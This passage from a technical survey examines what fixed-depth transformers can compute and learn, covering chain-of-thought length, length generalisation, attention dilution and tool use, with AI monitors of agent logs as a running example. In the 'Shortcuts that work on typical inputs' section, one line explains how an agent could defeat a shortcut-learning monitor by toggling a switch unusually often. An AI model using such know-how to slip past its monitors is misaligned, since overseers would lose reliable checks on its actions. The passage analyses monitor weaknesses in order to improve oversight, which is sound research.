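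Across all the benchmark's tasks, document length made little difference to the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 74.5 on the shortest documents and 71.8 on the longest. Reasoning made a larger difference, but mainly for models trained to use it. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's overall score from 56 to 70, whereas asking Llama 3.1 405B to think step by step added less than one point. The small Qwen3-4B with reasoning did about as well as Qwen3-32B without it.

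False alarms are a serious problem with real documents. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) used two language models, each with two kinds of prompt, to look for contradictions in ten privacy policies. The models flagged 120 contradictions, of which only 18 were real. Even with the best combination of model and prompt, only about a quarter of the flagged contradictions were real, and no real contradiction was flagged by all four combinations.

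Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, reduced false alarms by splitting the work into small comparisons. One of their collections of workplace policies has 1,755 clauses, which make about 1.5 million pairs. Their system first searches for the 25 clauses most likely to conflict with each clause, which leaves about 31,000 pairs. A cheap model narrows these to 490. A stronger model then reads each remaining pair, along with the five clauses before and after each clause in the pair.

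The researchers planted 100 contradictions in this collection. With GPT-5.1 as the final judge, the system found 76 of them and raised 5 false alarms. When the system was not shown the surrounding clauses, it found 81 but raised 29 false alarms, often because it missed an exception in a neighbouring clause. The system also found five real contradictions in published policies. For example, two policies at one university required different forms for the same discrimination report.

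Sami and colleagues also gave two other models whole documents and asked them to find every contradiction in each one. The models found more than 90% of the planted contradictions, but fewer than 14% of the passages they flagged were real contradictions. The two-stage system did much better on the same task, but it only compares pairs, so it would miss the clash among the four engineers' shifts.

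*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) applies pairwise checking to the written rules that AI models are supposed to follow. Two rules of equal authority are inconsistent if there is a possible situation where both apply and no response can satisfy both. The method requires a language model to describe such a situation and explain why exceptions or other context do not resolve the conflict. A person can then check the example without searching the whole rulebook. The rules may still conflict even if the model finds no such situation.

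## How much does written reasoning add?

Written reasoning lets a transformer get past the depth limit of a single pass. A fixed-depth transformer that writes enough tokens before it answers can in principle solve every problem in P, including following any number of swaps and checking any set of if-then rules. But it may need very many tokens, and it can make a mistake on any of them.

### How a written token adds depth

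During one pass, a layer can affect only later layers, so what layer 10 computes can affect layer 11 but not layer 9. Writing a token gets around this, because the token is fed into the first layer on the next pass. In a 32-layer model, a result that took all 32 layers to compute is then available to layer 1. If the model writes 1,000 tokens, it can therefore run about 32,000 layers in series. Each token carries little information, though, with less than 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000.

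Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that this is enough to follow any machine with a fixed number of states. Their method works as follows on the access log with nine entries:

| Entry | Change | Token the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grant Ana | {Ana} |
| 2 | Grant Ben | {Ana, Ben} |
| 3 | Revoke Ana | {Ben} |
| 4 | Grant Ana | {Ana, Ben} |
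| 5 | Revoke Ben | {Ana} |
| 6 | Swap Ana and Cleo | {Cleo} |
| 7 | Swap Cleo and Dan | {Dan} |
| 8 | Swap Ana and Ben | {Dan} |
| 9 | Swap Dan and Eve | {Eve} |

Each token stands for one of the 32 possible sets of people with access. A tenth token gives the answer.

To write the next token, the model needs the previous state, which is the token it has just written, and the next log entry. To find that entry, one attention head counts the tokens written so far by attending equally to them and a start marker. The marker has a value of 1 and the other tokens have a value of 0, so the head outputs 1 divided by the number of positions it attends to. A second head uses this output to fetch the right entry. The feed-forward network then looks up the new state in a table with 640 rows, one for each combination of 32 states and 20 changes.

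The second head has to match its count, q, to the position k of an entry. Merrill and Sabharwal use layer normalisation to produce the score

(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

which equals 1 only if q = k. With q = 6, entry 6 scores 1 and entry 7 scores 0.9997. Their proof assumes that attention goes entirely to the highest score, however small the margin. But the margin shrinks roughly as 1/(2q⁴), so after about 60 entries, neighbouring scores both round to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The proof shows that suitable weights exist for an idealised transformer, and real models must find the entry some other way.

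*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) gives a more realistic construction that stores positions in binary and uses ordinary softmax attention. Common 16-bit numbers are precise enough for texts of up to about 10^38 tokens, but the number of layers and their width must grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

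### How many tokens a problem needs

The same method works for a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The transformer writes one token for each of the machine's steps, recording what the machine wrote and where it moved. So a transformer can do in t tokens anything a Turing machine can do in t steps.

There are limits in the other direction too. An ordinary program can imitate a transformer that reads n tokens and writes t. It has to run n + t passes, each of which looks back at no more than n + t positions, so the total time is about (n + t)², ignoring logarithmic factors. To save memory, the program can store only the written tokens and recompute everything else, which takes memory proportional to t + log n. Merrill and Sabharwal combine these bounds into a hierarchy:

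| Tokens written for an input of length n | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Every finite-state task, and anything a Turing machine can do in linear time |
| About n² | Also finding paths through one-way links |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The 2023 paper proved only that problems solvable with chains of about log n tokens are in L. In their later work on depth, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that chains must grow faster than log n to handle all finite-state tasks, unless TC0 = NC1. This is because a circuit can try all the shorter chains in parallel. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^(c·log₂ n) = n^(c·log₂ V) chains of length c·log₂ n, which is polynomial in n. The circuit checks in constant depth whether the transformer would have written each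 chain, and exactly one chain passes.

This argument has little bearing on short chains in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and an input of 1,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible chains of ten tokens. A real model couldn't try them all in one pass, so ten tokens of reasoning may well help it.

Other constructions reach similar results under different assumptions. Brösamle and Eckstein point out that a 2024 construction by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues needs only a fixed number of bits per number, but its position vectors have to be designed for each problem.

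Some problems provably need long chains of thought. If a transformer reads n input tokens and writes t reasoning tokens, a program can simulate it in about (n + t)² time. A problem that takes n⁶ time therefore needs at least about n³ reasoning tokens. P contains such problems by the time hierarchy theorem, so this bound doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

For state tracking, n tokens of reasoning are enough and log n are too few, but the minimum also depends on the model's depth. The tree construction for swaps lets 32 layers combine 64 swaps in one pass. With a few more layers to locate each block of 64 swaps, a model could write down the state only once per block and track 2,000 swaps with about 32 tokens. But training may not find this method.

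Amiri, Huang, Rofin and Hahn (2025) studied minimum chain-of-thought lengths for transformers with hard attention. For parity, Hahn's adversary can fix some of the input bits so that each written token depends on only a bounded number of the others. Parity depends on every remaining bit, so the chain must grow in proportion to the input length. With softmax attention, parity needs no chain, so these minimums depend on the type of attention.

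### Filler tokens

A row of dots, or any other text the model could predict in advance, adds no serial depth, because the model could receive it all as input and process it in a single pass. The theorem on padding tokens therefore applies, and a model that writes polynomially many dots still solves only problems in TC0.

Dots can still help with some problems, such as finding three numbers in a list that add up to a multiple of M. With N numbers and N² dots, the model can assign one dot to each pair. The first layer copies each pair to its dot, the second looks for a number that completes the sum, and the third checks whether any dot found one. A list of 1,000 numbers would need a million dots. This method would not help with a long series of swaps, because no dot passes a result back to the bottom layer.

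### What a summary has to keep

A long chain of thought eventually exceeds the amount of text a model can read at once. One remedy is to write a summary and continue from the summary alone. Brösamle and Eckstein proved that a model can do this without losing any computing power if the summary contains everything the computation still needs. For a Turing machine, that means its internal state, the contents of its memory and its position in that memory.

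The model then has to read only as much text as the computation has memory, however many steps the computation takes. Brösamle and Eckstein make each stretch of reasoning about as long as the summary before it, because the model would spend most of its tokens copying if it summarized more often, and the text between summaries would become too long if it did so less often.

The summary also replaces the original input. A model halfway through an access log can reduce the first half to a list of who has access, but it must copy the unread half into the summary unless software supplies the log piece by piece. A summary that is sufficient for one question may be useless for another. For example, the list would show that Eve has access but not how she got it.

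Brösamle and Eckstein tested the method on Sudoku. They trained small transformers to imitate a standard search procedure that tries a digit, follows the consequences and backtracks when it gets stuck. Six layers were enough when the model wrote a summary after every 512 tokens of reasoning. Without summaries, a six-layer model trained on puzzles that took up to 16,384 tokens failed on many that needed well under that number. Adding two layers fixed this, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference.

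A larger, 12-layer model was trained with summaries, on Sudoku puzzles that took at most 4,096 tokens. It solved 99.96% of 10,000 test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest puzzles, which each took 1 to 9 million tokens. This worked because a hard Sudoku takes more steps than an easy one but no more memory.

### One long chain or many short ones

A developer can use a reasoning budget for one long chain or for a vote over the answers from many short ones. Voting over chains of constant length provably stays within TC0. Mirtaheri and colleagues also studied longer chains, using tasks in which a model must identify which of two points is connected to a starting point.

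In the paper's simplest task, a network has two separate paths of length L, and the model must find which endpoint is on the same path as the start. The paper assumes that a chain of thought can look up the neighbours of only one point at a time. Under that assumption, L − 1 lookups are always enough, but with (L − 2)/2 or fewer, any method is right exactly half the time. Voting doesn't help, because each vote is no better than chance. The assumption has only heuristic support, and a model with many layers can probably look several links ahead in one pass, so real chains could be shorter.

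Mirtaheri and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers on networks with a series of junctions, each with a short route, a long route and a dead end. They trained one model on examples that listed only the shortest path and another on full records of a search, including the wrong turns. On the largest networks, the search-trained model found a valid route every time, and the model trained on shortest paths never did.

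The second model could not identify the shorter route, so it picked a direction at random at each junction. Its chance of picking correctly every time is 1/(3 · 4^(d−1)), where d measures the length of the network. For d = 5, that is 1 in 768, so it would need about 530 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. For d = 10, it would need about 545,000.

Three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. They needed roughly a thousand tokens to do better than guessing, and used many of those tokens to describe their plan. Once the chains were long enough, voting did help, and beyond some point it improved accuracy with less compute than lengthening the chains further. A vote among quick verdicts therefore helps an overseer only if each verdict is already better than chance.

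### Maths problems with and without reasoning

In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) looked for the effect of serial depth in ordinary benchmarks. The study tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, mostly on 800 questions per benchmark. The models had to answer directly in one condition, usually within 32 tokens, and could reason for up to 2,048 tokens in the other.

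Reasoning raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH, and by 0 to 5 points on two sets of multiple-choice questions that mostly test knowledge. When writing short programs, the largest model gained 23 points and the smallest lost 29, which Kurtulush could not explain.

The gap was widest on problems with many steps. These are the results for the largest model:

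| Steps in the problem | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, reasoning | MATH, direct | MATH, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 98% | 46% | 88% |
| 2–3 | 54% | 95% | 31% | 88% |
| 4–6 | 18% | 92% | 22% | 85% |
| 7 or more | 7% | 93% | 15% | 83% |

Only 14 of the GSM8K problems had seven or more steps, so the 7% is one correct answer. The gain from reasoning remained about 60 to 65 points when the names and numbers were changed, so the models had not simply memorised the problems.

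These results fit the theory, but they do not show that the models had reached an architectural limit. Kurtulush calls the maths benchmarks P-complete, a label that applies only to problems whose size can grow without limit. The largest model has 64 layers, which could well be enough for seven arithmetic steps.

Reasoning also gives a model more computation of every kind, not only more serial depth, and the study could not separate the two effects. A third condition, in which the models wrote filler tokens instead of reasoning, would have helped.

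### Logic problems where reasoning made things worse

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, found cases in which written reasoning lowered accuracy. They generated more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, each with a computer-checkable proof that it is true or false. They then fine-tuned open models from three families, some to write the proof before giving a verdict and others to give the verdict immediately. They trained all the models on statements whose proofs were no longer than the median and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

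The models that wrote proofs generally did better on varied statements with fairly short proofs. The models that answered directly did better on two narrower families of statements, by up to 50 points on one of them. That family was based on the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two pigeons, but with each pigeon allowed to use only certain holes.

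The models that wrote proofs made fewer ordinary mistakes, but they often failed to finish. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a Kempner Institute research summary, suggests that long reasoning dilutes the information a model needs to answer correctly.

However, a question can have a long proof without needing many steps to answer. Proofs of pigeonhole statements can be exponentially long in this system, yet a standard matching algorithm can determine in polynomial time whether every pigeon can have its own hole. In the other family where direct answers did better, the model only has to check whether one statement appears in a list, which one attention head can do. The models that wrote proofs had learned a slow method for questions that have fast ones. The experiment shows that reasoning can hurt when a model follows the wrong procedure, but not that reasoning fails on tasks that need many steps.

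Tong and colleagues also point out that their models copied ready-made proofs. Models trained by reinforcement learning develop their own ways of reasoning, so they may avoid this problem. Even among the copied proofs, some with correct verdicts were invalid, so an overseer can't take the written reasoning as evidence just because the answer is right.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely on puzzles above a certain size. They tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With three pegs, this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.

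Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi fell to almost zero at around eight disks, or 255 moves. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made no real difference.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. In another of the puzzles, River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. Some versions had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three. Lawsen also argued that the models were cutting long answers short. When asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

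Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles but defended their main result. With eight disks, the models typically made their first wrong move at about move 40, long before they could have run out of space. They also objected that writing a program does not test whether a model can carry out the steps itself. That is true, but the distinction may not matter to an overseer who only needs the right answer.

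*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025), a replication, supported one side on the Tower of Hanoi and the other on River Crossing. On the Tower of Hanoi, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to give only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position. It still struggled with about eight or more disks, so the length of the answer doesn't fully explain the failures. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, however, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. Its hardest cases were four or five pairs with a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

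None of this points to an architectural limit. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, and a model that writes down the position after every move needs very little depth per token. A small, constant error rate could explain a sudden collapse, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If a model made a mistake on 1% of moves, it would solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and less than 1% with nine.

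A constant error rate does not explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. DeepSeek-R1 also failed at eight disks when the researchers turned off random sampling, so its mistakes did not come only from sampling.

The eight-disk threshold applies to models from early 2025 and is a poor guide to models from late 2026. However, the StateBench results show that models still struggled with exact execution over long inputs in September 2026.

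### Errors become the constraint

With polynomially many tokens, a fixed-depth transformer faces only the limits that apply to any polynomial-time program.

The main drawback of written reasoning for a monitor is the time it takes. A monitor that writes 20 tokens for each of 2,000 log entries, at 100 tokens per second, would take nearly seven minutes, because it generates each token after the one before. A single-pass monitor processes the whole log at once.

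Accuracy is harder to achieve. If mistakes are independent and any one of them spoils the result, a monitor can make only about one mistake per 200,000 steps if it is to get 2,000 steps right 99% of the time. The transformer in the Sudoku experiment did better than this. It solved 92 of 100 puzzles that each took at least a million tokens, which implies at most about one fatal mistake per 12 million tokens. But that model had trained on a single procedure, with examples of every step, whereas a general-purpose monitor has to work out what to do with each new log.

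This calculation leaves out models' ability to correct mistakes, which depends on what record they keep of earlier steps. *LEAD* (2026) describes a setup for the Tower of Hanoi in which the model sees only the current position and returns one move and the next position. This prevents long texts from confusing the model, but also leaves it without a record that would reveal an earlier mistake.

If the monitor keeps its full chain, a second model can check all the steps in a single pass, because they are already written down. If this checker caught 99% of mistakes and the monitor could redo the steps that failed, the monitor could make 100 times as many mistakes and be just as reliable. Running the steps as a program would avoid most of these mistakes, if the model translated the log correctly.

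## If the right weights exist, why can training still miss them?

Training changes a model's weights in small steps meant to reduce the error on the training examples. These steps may rarely lead to the weights that solve a task. They may also lead to weights that do just as well on the training examples but fail on longer or less typical inputs.

### Parity and sensitive functions

Fixed-depth transformers can compute parity, yet Altabaa and colleagues could not train one to do it on eight-bit strings. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traces the difficulty to average sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that change the answer, averaged over all strings. For 1,000-bit strings, average sensitivity is 1,000 for parity, about 25 for majority, and 1 for checking whether the string begins with a 1.

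One bit among n shifts the output of softmax attention by only about 1/n, so a model that computes a sensitive function needs large weights or a layer normalisation that magnifies small differences. Hahn and Rofin proved that

C · B ≥ s / √(n · log n) − H/n

where s is the average sensitivity, H is the number of attention heads in a layer, B is the average squared magnification, and C is a number that grows with the size of the weights. For parity, s equals n, so the right-hand side grows like √(n / log n), and longer strings require ever larger weights or ever more magnification. For majority, the right-hand side does not grow.

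Magnification makes a model fragile, because a slight change in the weights can greatly change how much it magnifies. Suppose a transformer computes parity exactly, with outputs of 1 and −1, and someone changes its weights slightly in a random direction. Hahn and Rofin proved that, however small the change, a wide model's average squared error is close to 1 or higher on long enough strings. A model that always output 0 would have an error of 1. The changed model may still work on short strings. The weights that compute parity on long strings therefore lie at a sharp minimum, meaning that the error rises steeply when they change slightly.

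Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. For parity, the minima became sharper as the strings got longer. For majority and two other functions with low sensitivity, the sharpness was orders of magnitude lower and barely changed. On 25-bit strings, the error on parity dropped suddenly, just as the sharpness jumped.

The theorem covers only encoders. It describes the error near a solution, not the path that training takes, and it doesn't give the input length at which the difficulty begins. Training can also succeed. Hahn and Rofin obtained models that computed parity on 25 bits, after discarding the runs that failed. The same task can look learnable or impossible to learn depending on how the experimenter trains the model.

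### Shortcuts that work on typical inputs

Liu and colleagues trained shallow transformers to track 19 machines, including a parity counter, over sequences of 100 symbols. The training data gave the correct state after every symbol. For each machine, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate, although training was unstable.

The parity models' errors suggest that they had learned to count the 1s and then look up whether that count was odd. About 99.8% of random 100-bit strings have between 35 and 65 ones, so the models had almost no chance to learn what to do with a count of 20 or 90. Their accuracy fell when the share of 1s moved away from one half and when the strings were longer. LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, made no such errors.

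A monitor with this shortcut would correctly report a switch's setting after an ordinary number of toggles. An agent could make the monitor fail by toggling the switch unusually often, and a test on typical logs would not reveal the problem.

### Which tasks carry over to longer inputs

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to predict when a model trained on short inputs will work on longer ones. The method uses C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting. A C-RASP program can count how many positions so far have some property, add, subtract and compare these counts, and use the results as properties for further counts. In the version for models with position information, programs can also look back a limited distance and use repeating patterns such as "every third position".

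Their theorem concerns an idealised learner. For each length n, the learner considers the transformers that give the right output on every input up to length n/2, and picks one that is close to the simplest. Extra layers, large weights, high precision and attention between distant positions all count against simplicity. If a C-RASP program exists for the task, the chosen transformer is right on all inputs up to length n once n is large enough. This holds because only finitely many algorithms are simple enough for the learner to keep choosing, and each wrong one is ruled out when the training data grows to include an input it fails on.

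Many tasks that a fixed-depth transformer can compute have no C-RASP program:

| Question about a log | Can a fixed number of layers answer it? | Does a C-RASP program exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Does it contain a grant? | Yes | Yes |
| Are there more grants than revocations? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the number of toggles odd? | Yes | No |
| Was the latest grant or revocation a grant? | Yes | No |
| Where is the ball after many swaps of five cups? | Not unless TC0 = NC1 | No |

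The fourth question matters most for oversight, because its answer determines who has access to a file. One attention head can answer it by giving later entries a higher score. But the idealised learner penalises attention scores that depend on position over long distances, so it isn't guaranteed to find this method. Counting entries doesn't work either, because after "grant, grant, revoke" the grants outnumber the revocations but the user has no access. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) uses C-RASP's inability to express this kind of lookup to explain why transformers keep making occasional errors on flip-flop tasks, which ask for the latest value written to a memory cell.

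Counting works if the log records only changes. Grants and revocations then alternate, so a user who started without access has access exactly when grants outnumber revocations.

The experiments fit these predictions well. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The tasks included 17 patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can check. The models handled longer inputs on the 13 patterns that have C-RASP programs and failed on the other four.

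*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient procedure for deciding whether a pattern of this kind has a C-RASP program. Transformers generalize to longer strings when the pattern consists of the blocks ab and bbaa in any order, but not when it consists of ab and aabb. In the pattern with bbaa, counting is enough to track the position within a block. In the pattern with aabb, the strings aabba and abaab have the same letter counts, but an a can come next only after aabba. More elaborate counting does not solve this problem, so the pattern has no C-RASP program.

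Yang and colleagues then trained transformers on 125 patterns, again using strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. Models for patterns in C-RASP stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training length, while the others usually failed soon after it. The researchers chose model sizes by accuracy on the longest strings and plotted only the best run for each pattern. The failures outside C-RASP are more convincing because they occurred even in the best runs, but an ordinary run on a pattern in C-RASP may do worse than the one plotted.

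These models had no position information. In the StateBench experiments, small transformers with rotary position encoding kept their accuracy on overwriting until logs were about ten times the training length. Transformers can therefore still generalize to somewhat longer inputs on a task outside C-RASP. The theory doesn't predict how much longer, or how long the training inputs must be for tasks inside C-RASP.

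### Attention spreads out

Chiang and Cholak's models showed how attention to a single entry gets diluted as the input grows. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that ordinary softmax attention cannot stay focused on one item as the number of items grows without limit. If the highest and lowest scores in a head differ by δ, no item among n can receive a share larger than

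exp(δ) / n

If the set of possible input vectors is finite and the layers are continuous, the weights limit how large δ can be, so every share eventually shrinks towards zero.

On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the spread δ averaged 5.7 across the heads of Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. A head with that spread can give any one token at most about 7% of its attention in such a file, or 0.3% in a text of 100,000 tokens. The head with the widest spread had a δ of 14.8, so the bound has no effect on it in texts shorter than about 2.6 million tokens.

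Veličković and colleagues trained a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Larger weights could have prevented much of this drop. If all the other items had the same score, scoring the largest item 14.3 higher would keep 99% of the attention on it, even among 16,384 items. But once a head focuses sharply enough for its training examples, widening the gap barely reduces the error, so training does little to widen it further. The failure at these sizes is therefore a learnability limit, although the theorem establishes an expressivity limit for long enough inputs.

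Sharpening attention after training helps only a little, partly because the wrong item may have the highest score. A method that adjusts the sharpness for each input raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items, and from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384. Applying it during Gemma 2B's fine-tuning as well helped more, improving results on nearly all of 30 algorithmic tasks. The theorem does not cover attention that picks exactly one item, is limited to nearby positions, or has shares that need not add up to one.

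### Training on the steps

Labels for intermediate steps can make a sensitive function much easier to learn. If a model writes down the parity so far after each bit, the next value depends only on the previous value and one new bit. Hahn and Rofin proved that the sensitivity of each step stays below a fixed number for strings of any length. In their experiments, the minima stayed fairly flat even for strings of around 300 bits.

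The model also has to find its place in a long input, an ability that may not carry over to longer texts. Liu and colleagues solved this by having their transformers write out steps and biasing them towards recent tokens. The transformers then matched the LSTMs on longer strings.

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, changed the format of the steps instead. For the string 1101, their model writes "even, odd, even, odd". It writes one more word than there are 1s, and the last word is the answer. To stop at the right point, it only has to compare the number of words written with the number of 1s. Trained on strings of up to 30 bits, this model still worked on 60-bit strings, while one trained on a more ordinary chain of thought failed.

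Kraus and colleagues also proved that if a C-RASP program can produce the chain of thought for a yes-or-no problem, the problem is in TC0. A transformer with hand-chosen weights can solve every problem in P using chain of thought, but with a fixed vocabulary, the guarantee for longer inputs covers only problems in TC0. The guarantee extends to every computable problem if the vocabulary grows with the input, so that each position can have its own label, or signpost. A real model reads a limited number of tokens, so it needs only a limited number of signposts. In an experiment with swaps of five objects, signposts let a model handle sequences 1.7 times as long as those in training, and recording changes improved the results further.

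The format of the input matters too. Kraus and colleagues gave three open models (7 to 70 billion parameters) code that repeatedly assigned new values to variables. The models had to give the final values without reasoning. The models did much better when a comment beside each assignment recorded the old and new values. Logs that record both values might similarly help a single-pass monitor.

### Learning to do without the written steps

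A model can also train with written steps and then learn to answer without them. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, proved that this works for a version of parity in which only k of the n bits count and the model does not know which. When k grows in proportion to n, no method that takes polynomially many steps using slightly inaccurate gradients can learn this task from the final answers alone. (A gradient gives the direction in which changing the weights reduces the error fastest.)

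With k = 16, the written reasoning combines the relevant bits in pairs, which gives 8 results, then 4, then 2, then the answer. Training starts with all these results visible. Each later stage replaces another level with blanks, so one more layer must compute its part internally. After log₂ k stages, the model gives the answer in a single pass. If each stage uses slightly more than n² new examples and one training step, the error on new strings is almost certainly close to zero for large n.

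The proof depends on strong assumptions:

- The model has log₂ k layers, so its depth grows with the task.
- The input includes k − 1 extra positions where the model can store intermediate results.
- The training data contains the correct intermediate results, so whoever prepares it must know which bits count.
- Gates set in advance make each layer work on only one level of results, and a special mask hides the other results on that level.
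- The feed-forward part is a fixed function that turns the average of two bits into their product.
- Attention depends only on position, and training rounds the attention parameters to whole numbers after every step.

Training therefore only has to find which two earlier positions each result depends on. In an experiment with 30 bits, 16 of which affected the answer, a four-layer model of this kind reached 100% accuracy, and each layer attended to the right pairs. The theorem shows that supervision can remove a barrier to learning without requiring the model to write out steps when it is used. It does not cover standard transformers or establish whether the trained model would work on longer strings.

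### Telling the two limits apart

A successful experiment says more about expressivity than a failed one:

| Result | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| One run is right on every input of a given length | Suitable weights exist for that length |
| Hand-built weights work, but training does not find any that do | The model has a learnability limit |
| The same model fails with final answers only, but succeeds in one pass after training on steps | The first failure was a learnability limit |
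| A model is perfect at training lengths and fails on longer inputs | Suitable weights exist for the training lengths, but may not for longer ones |
| Every run fails | Neither limit |

An experimenter should first check whether the model fits its own training examples, then try more starting weights, more data, labels for intermediate steps and a different order of examples. If the model still fails, the experimenter may be able to show that the right weights exist by building them by hand, as Chiang and Cholak did for parity. For state tracking, Mozer and colleagues cite several training objectives meant to steer models towards solutions that combine many updates into one step.

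Failure after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the architecture can't do the task. Fine-tuning starts from weights learned for other purposes and usually changes them only modestly. If the weights that solve the task lie in narrow minima of the loss, far from that starting point, fine-tuning will probably miss them. Fine-tuning data also often contains only final answers, which can make a task unlearnable even when the right weights exist.

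## How far do tools, memory and extra models remove the limits?

A fixed-depth transformer with the right scaffolding can compute anything an ordinary computer can. The software around the model can run programs, store notes and call the model repeatedly, so the number of layers no longer limits the number of steps. In tests on long state-tracking tasks, tools have raised accuracy far more than extra reasoning. But a single-pass monitor can't use any of this, and some failures remain even with the best scaffolding.

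### Letting a program do the steps

A program of a few lines can follow the access log with nine entries. It stores true or false for each person, updates these values one entry at a time, and would be just as exact after nine million entries.

The model only has to write the program, which stays the same length however long the log is. If the log is in free text, the model must also translate each entry into a command. It can translate most entries independently, so this work can run in parallel and needs little serial depth.

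*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compared written reasoning with tool use for twelve models on eight kinds of task. Its main test, PermutationProbe, gives a model a starting order and a target order of 8, 12 or 16 items. The model must list swaps between neighbouring items that turn one order into the other, writing down the order after each swap. The 5,000 puzzles need between 1 and 60 swaps, and any list of swaps that reaches the target counts as correct.

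These are the results for puzzles that need more than 20 swaps:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 17–42%, depending on the model |
| Reasoning, with the minimum number of swaps given | 3.6 to 6.9 points higher |
| Reasoning, with encouragement to think for longer | 0.6 to 1.2 points higher |
| Reasoning, after fine-tuning on 5,000 worked solutions (Llama-3.1-8B only) | 0.9 points higher |
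| Access to a search program | 76–94% |

Accuracy with written reasoning fell as the puzzles got longer. GPT-4o solved 88% of puzzles needing up to 10 swaps, 43% of those needing 21 to 30, and 7% of those needing more than 50. With the search program, it solved 94%, 92% and 82% of the same three groups. Guo and colleagues define a model's "deterministic horizon" as the number of steps at which its unaided accuracy falls to 50%. On this test, the horizon was between 19 and 31 steps for all twelve models.

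The other seven tasks gave similar results. Four used artificial problems involving simple machines, modular arithmetic, Boolean circuits and short Python programs. Three used problems from existing benchmarks on software bugs, website navigation and database queries. On those three, the four models tested scored 21–44% with written reasoning and 84–95% with tools.

The size of the gap is partly due to the search program solving the whole PermutationProbe puzzle, so that the model only has to copy the two orders into a command and pass on the answer. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an exact solver gives an upper limit on the benefit of tools. A program that applied one swap at a time and returned the new order would have helped distinguish mistakes in tracking the order from mistakes in planning the swaps.

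### Is there an architectural ceiling?

Guo and colleagues argue that attention retrieves the current state less reliably as the reasoning gets longer. They see the tiny gain from fine-tuning as support for an "architectural ceiling". Their theory assumes that the chance of a mistake grows steadily from one step to the next. With the values they estimated for GPT-4o, it starts at about 2% per step and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step, which gives

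P(no mistake in m steps) ≤ exp(−0.02m − 0.0005·m(m + 1))

This comes to 50% at 22 steps and 34% at 30, close to GPT-4o's accuracy. But Guo and colleagues chose the two values to fit that accuracy, so the match does not test the explanation. The formula also follows from the assumed error rates alone, so it would apply equally to anything with those error rates, including a person.

A second theorem, which does concern attention, limits how much information one layer can retrieve. It relies on further modelling assumptions, including one about how many different values a head can distinguish. For a model with 96 heads, the limit is about 18,400 bits, whereas specifying the order of 16 items takes only about 44 bits. Guo and colleagues accept that this limit is too loose to explain the failures. They found that attention spreads out as reasoning continues, but they estimate that this accounts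 for only about 11% of the growth in errors. They attribute the rest to a loss of attention to key tokens, which they did not measure.

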